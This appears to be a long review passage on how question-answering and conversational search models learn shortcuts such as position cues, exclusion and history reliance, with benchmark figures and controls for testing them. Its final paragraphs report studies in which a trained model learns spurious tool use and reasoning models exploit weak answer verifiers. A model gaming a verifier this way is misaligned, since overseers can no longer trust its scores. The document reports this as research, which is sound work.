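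BiSon's score for asking questions, which penalises missing questions, fell to 1.28. The model had apparently almost stopped asking them, so its steady accuracy isn't evidence that it reads better. A model can become insensitive to a change by getting worse at the task, so a robustness test should report the accuracy as well as the drop.

ShARC-Mod separates BERT-QA from the program better than the original data did. The program scored 56.52 on ShARC-Mod's test cases, and BERT-QA's lead over it grew from 4.9 points to 9.5.

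### Combining the replies with logic

*Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* describes a system whose last step cannot depend on the order of the replies. A prompted language model, Llama 3 70B, splits the rule into yes/no questions and connects them in a logical formula. The system then gives each question a value of false, maybe or true, ranked from lowest to highest. "Maybe" means the question has not been answered yet. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, and "A or B" takes the higher.

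If both conditions are required and the user says no to the first, the formula gives min(false, maybe) = false, so the system can answer no without asking about the second. If the user says yes to the first, the formula gives min(true, maybe) = maybe, so the system asks about the second. Since min(true, false) equals min(false, true), the replies "yes, no" and "no, yes" produce the same answer.

The system had a micro accuracy of 79.0 on the original development set, about ten points above BERT-QA, though it fell to 70.2 on the test set. Only the component that checks conditions against the user's scenario was trained on ShARC, which partly protects the system from the dataset's patterns. The logic can't repair a bad formula. When the system's developers examined 160 errors, mistakes in writing the formula were the most common cause, at 29%.

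They considered 36% of the 160 errors borderline, meaning that the system's response could count as correct. In the tax example, the system often asked "Are you selling the item to an eligible charity?" The scorer always marked this wrong because the reference answers were based on the assumption that the user was selling to a charity. On some ShARC questions, a system therefore scores better by guessing than by asking a sensible question, so a perfect score wouldn't be a sign of careful reading.

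### Crossing off earlier answers

Because conditions in ShARC usually come up in order, a system can also choose its next question by elimination, crossing off the conditions it has already asked about and taking the next one without understanding any of them.

Excluding earlier answers can also help a system with QuAC's "anything else?" questions, because it has to answer them without repeating earlier information. Choi and colleagues reproduce a conversation about Daffy Duck in which the student asks how he has changed and learns that he was less anthropomorphic. The student then asks, "In what other ways did he change?" The word "other" rules out the first answer, but the system still has to find another change.

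Exclusion alone doesn't help a system much on QuAC. The average text has 401 tokens, the average answer has about 15, and the average conversation has seven questions. Even if no two answers overlapped, the earlier ones would cover less than a quarter of the text by the last question. Exclusion could help more when combined with a search near the previous answer, where few candidates remain.

Strict exclusion would also cause mistakes, because QuAC answers sometimes overlap. In a conversation about Augusto Pinochet, the student asks whether anything was noteworthy about his books, and the teacher answers that he plagiarised another writer in *Geopolitica*. When the student later asks what he plagiarised, the new answer begins with the same words and adds that the plagiarised paragraphs came from a 1949 presentation.

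Exclusion works best when there are few candidates and each fits only one question. Suppose an invented passage reads, "The village show had three prizes. Ines won the first, Omar won the second and Ruth won the third." The questions are "Who won the first prize?" (Ines), "And the second?" (Omar) and "And the third?" (Ruth). A system could answer the last question without knowing that the conversation was about prizes, by listing the names in the passage and removing the two it had already given.

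Exclusion means picking a candidate from the passage that hasn't already been used as an answer. If k candidates remain and the right one is among them, a random pick is correct with probability 1/k. Here k is 1, so exclusion always succeeds.

Four changes make reading and exclusion come apart:

| Change | Passage or conversation after the change | Correct answer to "And the third?" | Exclusion |
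|---|---|---|---|
| Add a candidate | Ines won the first and Omar won the second. Paul presented the third, which Ruth won. | Ruth | Paul or Ruth |
| Make an earlier answer correct again | Ines won the first, Omar won the second and Ines won the third. Ruth presented the prizes. | Ines | Ruth |
| Leave no valid candidate | Ines won the first and Omar won the second. The judges withheld the third. Ruth presented the other two. | No one | Ruth |
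| Falsify an earlier answer | The original passage, but the conversation gives Ruth as the winner of the first prize. | Ruth | Ines |

Adding one candidate is the weakest of these tests because a system that uses exclusion will still be right half the time. A tester would need many passages or several extra names to detect such a system. Putting Paul before Ruth also detects a system that takes the next name after the previous answer.

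Making Ines the correct answer twice exposes a system that avoids repeating answers. The version with no winner needs a further check, because some systems rarely decline to answer. The tester can ask "Who won the third prize?" without the earlier conversation. If the system replies that no one did, but answers "Ruth" in the conversation, the earlier answers caused the error. The same comparison would help with the first two changes.

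The last change leaves the passage unchanged and makes the conversation contradict it. A system might reasonably point out the contradiction, and the scorer should accept this as long as the system names Ruth. The false answer goes in the first place because a system that only repeated the previous answer would pass if the conversation gave Ruth as the winner of the second prize.

### When exclusion is a valid deduction

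Exclusion is sometimes a valid inference rather than a shortcut. The passage could instead read: "Ines, Omar and Ruth each won one of the show's three prizes. Ines won the first and Omar won the second." A careful reader can work out that Ruth won the third prize, even though this isn't stated directly.

The deduction is valid when four conditions hold: the earlier answers are true, the question has an answer among the candidates, no candidate can be the answer twice, and only one candidate is left. In this version, the first sentence guarantees the second and third conditions, and the passage confirms the earlier answers. A system that has read in the passage that the conditions hold is answering from the passage. If it assumes them because they usually hold, it is guessing, even though it gives the same answer.

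A tester can distinguish deduction from guessing by removing the guarantee. If the first sentence becomes "Ines, Omar and Ruth entered the show, which had three prizes", the passage no longer shows who won the third. A system that deduced the answer before should now decline to give one, while a system that guessed will still answer "Ruth".

Language models can use elimination as a sensible way to search. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) gave models logic problems in which they had to draw conclusions from a series of trials, then used another language model to classify the strategies in their responses. The models tended to shift towards elimination, taking the trials one at a time and discarding the possibilities that each ruled out. Evidence in the problem justified each step, whereas no evidence justifies crossing off Ines because her name has already come up.

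### What is known about exclusion in conversation

No published study seems to have measured how often conversational question answering systems rely on exclusion, or to have run the four tests above on them. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

Siblini and colleagues put false marks on the correct answers, and BERT's score fell. BERT may have learned to avoid marked words, but the false marks also gave it wrong information about how far the conversation had progressed, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

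Such avoidance can be shallow. In the Gary Oldman example from Chiang and colleagues, both models returned an unmarked copy of the previous answer, so if they were excluding anything, it was only the marked words, not the information in them.

### Exclusion inside a language model

A simpler task gives more direct evidence of exclusion. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across sentences like this, the model gave the right name (here, Mary) a higher probability than the repeated name (John) in 99.3% of cases.

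They traced this to 26 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Both the identity and the position of the repeated name contributed to the signal, and position had the larger effect.

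To test this account, they inserted a short sentence mentioning Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves. Mary is still the natural answer, but both names now occur twice. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

Pure exclusion would leave the model with no name to output, so it must also be doing something else. In a similar test, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the model still chose the right name with about 89% confidence. When they mentioned Mary three times and John twice, it favoured Mary on average.

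They also found that the 26 heads did better on the altered sentences in isolation than the complete model did. To isolate the heads, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model with averages. This happened to remove Mary's repetition from the input to the heads that detect repeated names and leave only John's, which led to the right answer. The isolated heads therefore succeeded partly because of the method, which is a risk in this kind of research.

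The studies show that a language model can learn a routine of exclusion without anyone designing it. They don't show how common such routines are in current models or in conversations about a text, because the sentences they used have no question or separate passage, and GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards.

### Models that repeat instead of excluding

Children use a similar kind of exclusion when they learn words. A child who sees a cup and an unfamiliar object and hears the new word "dax" tends to assume that it refers to the unfamiliar object. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity, and *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2019) proposed it as a goal for machine learning. According to *Deep daxes* (2020), standard neural networks tend instead to connect new inputs with familiar outputs, even where exclusion would improve their results.

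In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether 45 small language models trained on speech to children would repeat the object just named or choose the one left over. A typical test reads "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a", and exclusion would favour "book". Cacioli compared the probability of "cup" as the next word with and without the middle sentence.

Naming the cup made the models more likely to produce "cup" again. This happened in 85% to 100% of tests for every combination of model size and training time. The effect was weakest in the largest models with the most training, but it never reversed. A higher probability for "cup" doesn't always make it the most likely word, so these figures aren't error rates.

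The training data is a plausible cause. Adults repeat themselves a lot when they talk to small children, and the test nouns reappeared within three sentences 36% of the time on average. Only 0.06% of the sentences contained two of the nouns. A model trained on such speech can learn to predict repetition but has few examples from which to learn about contrast. Larger models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

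Cacioli also tested invented words. With the full setup, the models seemed to choose a new word over a familiar one in 2.7 of 8 cases on average. When the familiar object was missing from the context, leaving nothing to exclude, they did so in 6.0 of 8. The apparent exclusion came from similarities between the models' representations of the invented words. Without the second condition, a tester might have mistaken some of those choices for reasoning.

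### Elimination in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests supply a short list of candidates, which makes elimination easy to study. But they have no earlier answers to eliminate, so they don't show how models use a conversation.

Early chat models were poor at eliminating wrong answers when asked to. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon questions with two options and asked them to pick either the correct one or the incorrect one. The two tasks are equivalent when there are only two options, yet every model did worse when it had to pick the incorrect one. On one science dataset, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 98.2% of the time when it answered directly twice, but the answers it reached by elimination matched its direct answers only 72.3% of the time.

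A model that eliminates wrong options one by one is more likely to make a mistake when there are more options. If it had a 90% chance of removing a wrong option at each step, and the steps were independent, it would get through three steps without a mistake 73% of the time. When LLaMA-2 eliminated options this way, its accuracy fell with each step.

Models can also do surprisingly well when they see only the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks without showing them the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points.

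The researchers found no sign that memorised test answers explained the models' success without the question. They also showed the models one option at a time, so that they couldn't compare it with the others. On two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from how the options related to one another. They could sometimes reconstruct the missing question, but this didn't account for all of their success.

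More capable models still do this. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 language models, and all of them scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also analysed 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models and found that elimination was one of the strategies used. For example, a model rejected one option because spiders eat insects, not grass.

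That kind of elimination uses real knowledge of science, which the test is partly meant to measure. Other strategies were cruder, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Crude cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these samples passed several consistency checks, and the researchers treat them as informative but don't fully rely on them.

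One of their examples works much like the controls for the prize passage. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four options without the question, which was about a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer. The model now chose the glass bottle because it seemed to be the odd one out. This is a single case, but it shows how changing the options can expose a rule that gave the right answer before.

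Models may rely on the options even when they are given the question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did substantially better without a list of options. With the list, they often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to support one of the choices. Qwen3-8B without reasoning did worse when the options were removed, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%. The same list can therefore hurt one model and help another, so the effect of removing it has to be measured for each model.

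## Finding passages from the history while ignoring the current question

In all the tests so far, the system received the right passage along with the question. In a harder version of the task, usually called conversational search, it must first find that passage in a collection of millions. A conversation about one film tends to draw on a few passages about that film, so a system can often take another shortcut and find the right passage from the earlier questions and answers alone.

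Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, measured this shortcut mainly on QReCC. In this dataset, 78% of the questions come from QuAC. The rest come from TREC's 2019 track on conversational assistance or from conversations that start from real search-engine questions. The dataset's collection has 54 million passages.

### Searching by keyword and by meaning

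BM25 is a keyword search formula that scores each passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the last. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages, because they match more query words by chance. BM25 ignores word order, so if the query is a whole conversation, the current question is a few words among many.

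Dense retrieval compares lists of numbers instead of words. The Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses two BERT networks. One turns the conversation X, including the current question, into a list of numbers E_Q(X), and the other turns each passage p into a list E_P(p). The retriever scores each passage by the dot product sim(X, p) = E_Q(X)·E_P(p) and returns the passages with the highest scores. After training, a query and a passage can have similar lists even if they share few words.

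Kim and Kim's main measure is recall at 10, the percentage of questions for which the right passage is among the first ten results.

### Searching without the question

BM25 had a recall at 10 of 65.1 when Kim and Kim used the full conversation as the query. When they removed the current question, it scored 58.4, about 90% of that. It scored 46.4 when the query was only the last answer. It did badly when the query was only the current question, since a question like "how old was the actor?" contains few useful keywords.

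The current question matters more further down the ranking. Within the first hundred results, BM25 found the right passage 82.8% of the time with the question and 63.9% without it. With the history alone, BM25 tends to rank the passage near the top or not find it at all.

A DPR dense retrieval model trained on full conversations scored 59.1, while another that never received the current question scored 46.5. The model without the question came close to GPT2QR, which scored 50.5. GPT2QR uses the language model GPT-2 to rewrite the question so that it makes sense by itself, then searches for the rewritten question with BM25.

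These results show how well a model can find passages from the history alone, but not how much the ordinary DPR relies on the history. The results from the position-only models that Chiang and colleagues trained have the same limitation.

### Splitting the questions by topic

Kim and Kim then divided some of the questions into three groups: the first question of a conversation, questions that switch topic, and questions that don't. To decide whether the topic had changed, they compared the vocabulary of the right passage with that of the right passage for the previous question. The table gives recall at 10:

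| Retriever | All questions | First | Topic switch | No switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.1 | 56.1 | 36.3 | 90.8 |
| BM25 without the current question | 58.4 | – | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT2QR | 50.5 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| DPR | 59.1 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| DPR without the current question | 46.5 | – | 30.2 | 75.5 |

Without the question, DPR does only 5.3 points worse when the topic stays the same, but 20.1 points worse when it changes. The ordinary DPR must therefore use the question to some extent, but an evaluation made up mostly of questions on a constant topic would hardly show whether it did.

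The split also changes which system looks better. DPR beats GPT2QR by 8.6 points overall, but it leads only on questions that stay on the same topic, and does slightly worse on first questions and topic switches.

BM25 and GPT2QR use the same keyword search, but BM25 searches with the conversation and GPT2QR with a rewritten question. On topic switches, using the rewritten question raises recall from 36.3 to 52.8, but on other follow-ups it lowers recall from 90.8 to 65.7. Words from the history help the search while the conversation stays on one topic, but they outweigh the words of the current question when the topic changes.

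The groups are small (267 first questions, 573 switches and 279 questions without a switch, out of 8,209 in total) and exclude the questions from QuAC. The definition of a switch also favours BM25 in the last column. If two passages share much of their vocabulary, a keyword search based on the previous answer is likely to find both, so a score of 90.3 without the current question is less surprising than it looks.

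Some datasets can't support such a split. In OR-QuAC, a version of QuAC for search, every question in a conversation has the same correct passage. BM25 found it in the first five results 30.6% of the time when it searched with only the conversation's first question, and 24.9% of the time when it searched with all the questions so far. A system could do well on OR-QuAC by searching once and reusing the results.

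### Training with hard negatives

DPR learns by comparing the right passage, p⁺, with a set of wrong ones, p₁⁻, p₂⁻ and so on. Training adjusts the two networks to reduce

L = −log [exp(sim(X, p⁺)) ÷ (exp(sim(X, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(X, pⱼ⁻)))],

which is small when the right passage scores far above the wrong ones. To save computation, the usual method processes a batch of conversations together (256 in this case) and uses the right passages for the others as the wrong passages for each.

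These random negatives leave the shortcut intact because they are too easy to reject. One QReCC conversation is about the James Bond film *A View to a Kill*. After learning that its star, Roger Moore, was 58 when it came out, the user asks, "in how many films did the actor play the character?" If the other passages in the batch are about volcanoes and tax law, the model can pick out the one about Moore from the history alone, and so make L small.

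A hard negative is a wrong passage that resembles the right one, such as a passage about Moore's age. The history fits both passages, so the model needs the question to distinguish them. Kim and Kim's most successful method has three steps:

1. Train DPR in the usual way, with random negatives.
2. Search the collection with this model for each training conversation, and collect wrong passages from the top 100 results.
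3. Train DPR again, adding one of these passages, chosen at random, to the negatives for each conversation.

They also tried collecting hard negatives in two other ways, by searching with BM25 for the whole conversation and by using an existing DPR model to search for a human-written standalone version of the question. Recall at 10 improved with all three:

| Source of hard negatives | All questions | First | Topic switch | No switch |
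|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| Search with the standalone question | 71.6 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 86.7 |
| BM25 search with the conversation | 73.5 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| The model's own search results | 76.1 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 88.1 |

The best method also required a lot of computation. Training took two hours, but preparing the QReCC collection for search took 28 hours on eight graphics processors, and searching it took another 11. In preliminary trials, Kim and Kim masked the history to make the model rely more on the question, but this helped less than hard negatives did.

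They conclude that hard negatives reduce dependence on the shortcut, because recall rose by more points on first questions and topic switches than on questions that stayed on the same topic. But recall on same-topic questions was already high and had less room to rise. Errors fell by 38% on those questions, more than on first questions (34%) or switches (26%). Hard negatives clearly made DPR a better retriever. One could test whether they also made it depend less on the history by removing the question from the retrained model's input and checking whether its score falls further than the original model's did.

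Kim and Kim use the Bond conversation to illustrate the shortcut. When trained without hard negatives, DPR ranked a passage about Moore's age records first, which they attribute to the previous answer. When trained with hard negatives, it ranked the expected passage first, a short biography. However, the passage about records also answers the question, because it mentions Moore's "seven appearances as 007". QReCC's scoring counts it as a miss because it isn't the listed passage. Using such a passage as a hard negative would train the model to reject a correct result.

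Mo, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval*, take hard negatives from the conversation itself. They add each earlier question, with its passage, to the current question and check whether this improves the search. The earlier passage becomes an extra positive example if it does, and otherwise a hard negative, so that training penalises the model when it retrieves that passage for the current question.

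### Whether newer retrievers still follow the old topic

Many newer retrievers are built from large language models, but they still have trouble with earlier topics unless they are trained for conversation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several of these retrievers on QReCC and TopiOCQA in *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search*. TopiOCQA is a dataset designed around topic changes, with conversations that average 13 turns and cover four Wikipedia articles (*A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems*, 2025).

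One of the retrievers was GritLM, a model with seven billion parameters that can both search and write. The scores below are mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 100 points if the right passage comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on:

| Query given to GritLM | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| Current question only | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Current question and last three turns | 24.3 | 24.9 |
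| Current question and full history | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| GritLM's own rewrite of the question | 31.7 | 26.1 |

Adding the older turns lowered the score by 3.6 points on TopiOCQA but only 0.9 on QReCC, where topics change less. The same model scored 11 points higher on TopiOCQA when it first wrote out what the user meant. It could evidently work out much of the user's meaning from the conversation, but its search didn't make full use of that ability.

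Longer input might hurt a retriever for other reasons, so Yang and colleagues also counted how often the results matched the right passages for earlier questions instead of the current one. This happened most often with GritLM and least often with their own version of it, which was trained on TopiOCQA conversations and scored 42.2 on the dataset with the full history. Their version takes the whole conversation as input but builds its search representation only from the words of the current question, and it is trained to bring that representation closer to the one for a good rewrite of the question.

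*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a benchmark of 110 conversations that people wrote while using a live search and answering system. When the search used the full conversation, or even a few turns of it, the retriever often returned the same passages over and over. Searching with only the last question worked better.

This is the opposite of the result on QReCC, and the way the conversations were created probably explains much of the difference. Katsis and colleagues told annotators to ask questions that needed new passages, and fewer than a fifth of the later questions depended on earlier turns for their meaning. A fixed rule about how much history to include can therefore work on one benchmark and fail on another.

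Searching with the history usually helps when each turn adds a clue to the same question. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split complex questions into such clues and simulated 1.5 million conversations. Compared with asking the full question at once, splitting it lowered the F1 of the final answers by 5.1 points when the system searched with all the user's turns and by 7.1 when it searched with only the latest. With BM25, however, F1 fell more with all the turns (6.5 points) than with only the latest (3.6).

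*TRIAD* (Wu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for product search with images. Some of its users change an earlier request, for example from orange to blue, while others only add conditions. In 39 of 40 comparisons, systems ranked suitable products lower when the request was spread over several turns than when a single turn gave the same final request.

### Rewriting the question first

Many current systems use a language model to write a standalone question from the conversation, then search with only that question instead of the raw history. In an example from MTRAG, a user asks who runs Apple and then "its address?", which becomes "What is the address of Apple Inc?"

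Rewriting questions raised recall at 5 from 49% to 52% with the best retriever tested on MTRAG. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor in which 46% of the questions used to test retrieval depend on earlier turns. Rewriting raised recall from 39% to 52% on those questions and from 40% to 46% on the others.

Even with rewriting, recall on MTRAG was 89% for first questions and 47% for later ones. Recall was only 48% for later questions that made sense by themselves, and the retriever never received the earlier turns directly, so old topics can't explain most of the gap. The first questions came from existing datasets or from documents that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the relevant passages may have been easier to find.

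Stronger rewriting models seem to handle topic changes well. In *CompCQR*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided TopiOCQA's questions by whether the topic had just changed. Their system did slightly worse after a change with Llama 3.1 8B, but not with GPT-4.1 mini. In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses GPT-4.1 for rewriting and came second of 38 teams in a retrieval competition based on MTRAG. Its search results didn't clearly get worse as conversations grew longer, although its answers did.

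Rewriting can still fail if the language model stays on the old topic. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined the openings of unrelated TopiOCQA conversations and asked ten language models at each turn whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier turns were still relevant. At the first turn after each join, no earlier turn was relevant, so the correct list was empty. Llama 3.1 8B listed at least one old turn in 88% of these cases and Gemma 3 12B in 78%, sometimes even after recognising that the subject had changed. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of cases and the reasoning model o3 in 0.3%.

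A model could score perfectly on this measure by never listing anything. Phi-4 also had a rate of 0.2%, but its F1 for detecting changes of subject was only 37 out of 100, against 97 for o3. Casual chat was harder than TopiOCQA even for o3, which carried over old turns in 31% of cases. The test doesn't involve searching for passages, and it is separate from the problem of language models relying on their own earlier replies. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

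## Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to bring its answers closer to the reference answers, without checking how the model reached them. If the sentence after the previous answer usually contains the next one, a model that only looks there can do nearly as well as one that reads. This explains why a model can learn a shortcut, but not why it would learn one first when the same questions could also teach it to read. The most detailed evidence comes from single questions without a conversation, because researchers can control which shortcuts those questions allow.

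### Questions with and without a shortcut

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, suspected that models rely on shortcuts because so many training questions allow them. Existing datasets don't label these questions, so the researchers built two new datasets from SQuAD in which every question has a shortcut version and a hard version. The hard version requires the model to recognise a paraphrase, which the researchers produced by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back to English.

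In the first dataset, the shortcut is to match the question word, for example by answering a "who" question with any person. One passage says Forbes rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and a later sentence mentions an album with Lisa. The question is "Who was named the most influential music girl?" In the hard version, the model has to connect "most influential" with "most powerful" to choose between the two names. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only candidate.

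In the second dataset, the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The hard version contains only a paraphrase of the sentence with the answer. The shortcut version contains both the paraphrase and the original.

The datasets have 7,072 and 8,514 pairs. Lai and colleagues checked 40 pairs by hand and found that 76 of the 80 questions had a correct answer in the passage. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions required the paraphrase. The labels are mostly right, but some "hard" questions are easier than intended.

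They then trained BERT and the older reader BiDAF on datasets containing 0% to 90% shortcut questions. On the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90%. Its score on shortcut questions changed much less. BERT also got worse at hard questions as the share of shortcut questions rose, and so did both models on the second dataset.

One hard question asks when Luther graduated, and the passage gives 1501 for his entry to university and 1506 for his master's degree. BiDAF tended to choose 1506 when it had trained only on hard questions. When more than 70% of its training questions were shortcut questions, it learned that "when" calls for a date but not which date to choose.

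Part of the drop may come from training on fewer hard questions. When 90% of the training questions had shortcuts, only about 630 of the 6,306 in the first dataset were hard. Training a model on those 630 alone would show how much harm the shortcut questions do beyond replacing hard ones.

### What models learn first

Lai and colleagues measured the difficulty of each version by training BERT on 1,000 questions of one kind and checking how quickly it fitted them. On the first dataset, it reached an F1 of 90 after 250 training steps on the shortcut versions and 350 on the hard ones. They also blocked some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer to see how many it needed. It reached an F1 of 91 with 96 units on the shortcut versions but needed 384 on the hard ones. The layers below remained intact, so this test measures how much information the final choice of answer requires, not how large a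 network has to be to learn paraphrase.

When the training data contained both shortcut and hard questions, the models learned the shortcut first. Their scores on shortcut questions rose quickly, and the gap between those scores and their scores on hard questions widened. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF's F1 on the shortcut versions reached about 85 early and stayed there, while its score on hard questions barely moved for the next 800 steps. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the score on hard questions climbed above 60.

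A simple formula shows why the mixture might matter. If a share s of the training questions allows the shortcut, the average error that training tries to reduce is

L = s × L(shortcut questions) + (1 − s) × L(hard questions).

Once the model has learned the shortcut, the first term is small, so learning to read can reduce L by at most the second term, which has a weight of only 0.1 when s is 0.9. Any change that helps with the hard questions but temporarily disrupts the shortcut then affects nine questions for every one it might improve.

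Lai and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation. Their curves are consistent with it but don't prove it, and learning a shortcut early doesn't always prevent later learning. On the first dataset, BERT narrowed the gap slightly even when 90% of the questions were shortcut questions.

Some shortcuts are also easier to learn than others. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that allowed three shortcuts at once. A model could look for the answer in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type. They tested the models on questions where only one of the three worked. Both models did best where the answer was in the first sentence, and they gained most of that ability within the first several hundred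 training steps.

This is a plausible reason for the strong effect of position marks on QuAC. A model can look in the first sentence, or near a marked answer, without comparing the question with the passage. But Shinoda and colleagues tested a fixed place in the passage, whereas the place to look in QuAC moves with each answer.

### How data collection creates the patterns

The share of questions that allow a shortcut depends on how people produced the conversations. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, classified the questions on 50 passages from each dataset:

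| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail on the current topic | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Moves to a new topic | 21.6% | 35.4% |
| Returns to an earlier topic | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Share of the passage's sentences that the conversation covers | 63.3% | 28.4% |
| Number of questions | 722 | 302 |

CoQA's questioners could see the passage, so they could work through it from top to bottom. Reddy and colleagues divided each passage into ten chunks and found that the first questions were mostly about the first few chunks and later questions about later ones. QuAC's questioners, who couldn't see the passage, changed topic more often. In Yatskar's sample, their questions also didn't cover most of the sentences, partly because there were only six questions per passage, compared with about 14 for CoQA.

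Both datasets contain few returns to an earlier topic. An example in the bakery conversation would be asking "Where did she open it?" after the questions about the helpers. The answer, Leeds, is near the start of the passage, far from the previous answer. "She" means Nora, although Priya is the last woman mentioned. A model has to find the relevant earlier turn and ignore the more recent ones.

Training on CoQA or QuAC does little to teach a model to handle returns to earlier topics. If Yatskar's samples are representative, a model that failed every return but answered everything else perfectly would lose only about 3 points on CoQA and 6 on QuAC. A rule such as "use the last two turns" would therefore add little to the training loss and be hard to detect from the benchmark score.

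The problem becomes visible when topics change more often. *Phrase Retrieval for Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Conversational Dependency Modeling* (2023) took systems trained on OR-QuAC, where each conversation stays on one topic, and tested them on TopiOCQA, where conversations switch topics. Earlier systems did poorly. The paper's explanation is that they had learned to expect every turn to share a topic. The paper's own system, which searches for phrases instead of whole passages, did better after training on the same data, so a system's design also affects how well it handles topic changes.

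TopiOCQA's collection method made changes of topic easier. According to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems*, questioners saw only titles and section headings, while the people answering could follow links between articles. *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search* (2023) describes how the dataset also labels each question as a new topic, a return to an earlier one or a continuation. Researchers can therefore score returns separately instead of averaging them with other questions.

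Models also learn habits specific to one dataset. Yatskar found that BiDAF++ scored 60.6 on QuAC when trained on QuAC but only 31.2 when trained on CoQA. Differences in answer length probably account for some of the gap. Training on CoQA and then QuAC raised the score to 63.3, so the model had learned something useful from both.

### Whether large language models still learn such cues

BiDAF and BERT are tiny by current standards, and they had to learn much of the task from the datasets. Large language models can already read in many situations before further training, but they can still learn to rely on misleading cues in the new training data.

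In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in QuAC and trained three Llama 3 models on it. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One cue was position, with the correct answers always in the last 70% of the passage. When the share of training examples with this cue rose from 10% to 90%, average accuracy after ordinary training on correct answers fell from 43.9% to 32.0%. The largest model's accuracy fell almost as much as the others', from 45.2% to 34.4%.

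Planting an irrelevant word or date in the correct answers caused no such drop. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 46.9% with the word and from 39.9% to 42.3% with the date. The position cue hardly affected two other training methods, which use both good and bad answers, but their accuracy stayed at only about 30%. The results don't show whether the errors were mainly on answers near the start of the passage, as we would expect if the models had learned to look further down.

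Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy, can also teach a model to rely on irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, for which web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they added a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label to every factual question. The trained model then searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it.

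The model's accuracy on those problems hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it), because it could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. A test that scored only final answers would have missed the shortcut. The model learned such cues only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for the programming tool, where it made little progress. The study used one training run per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

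Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit a weak check on their answers, and that a stricter check during training prevents this.

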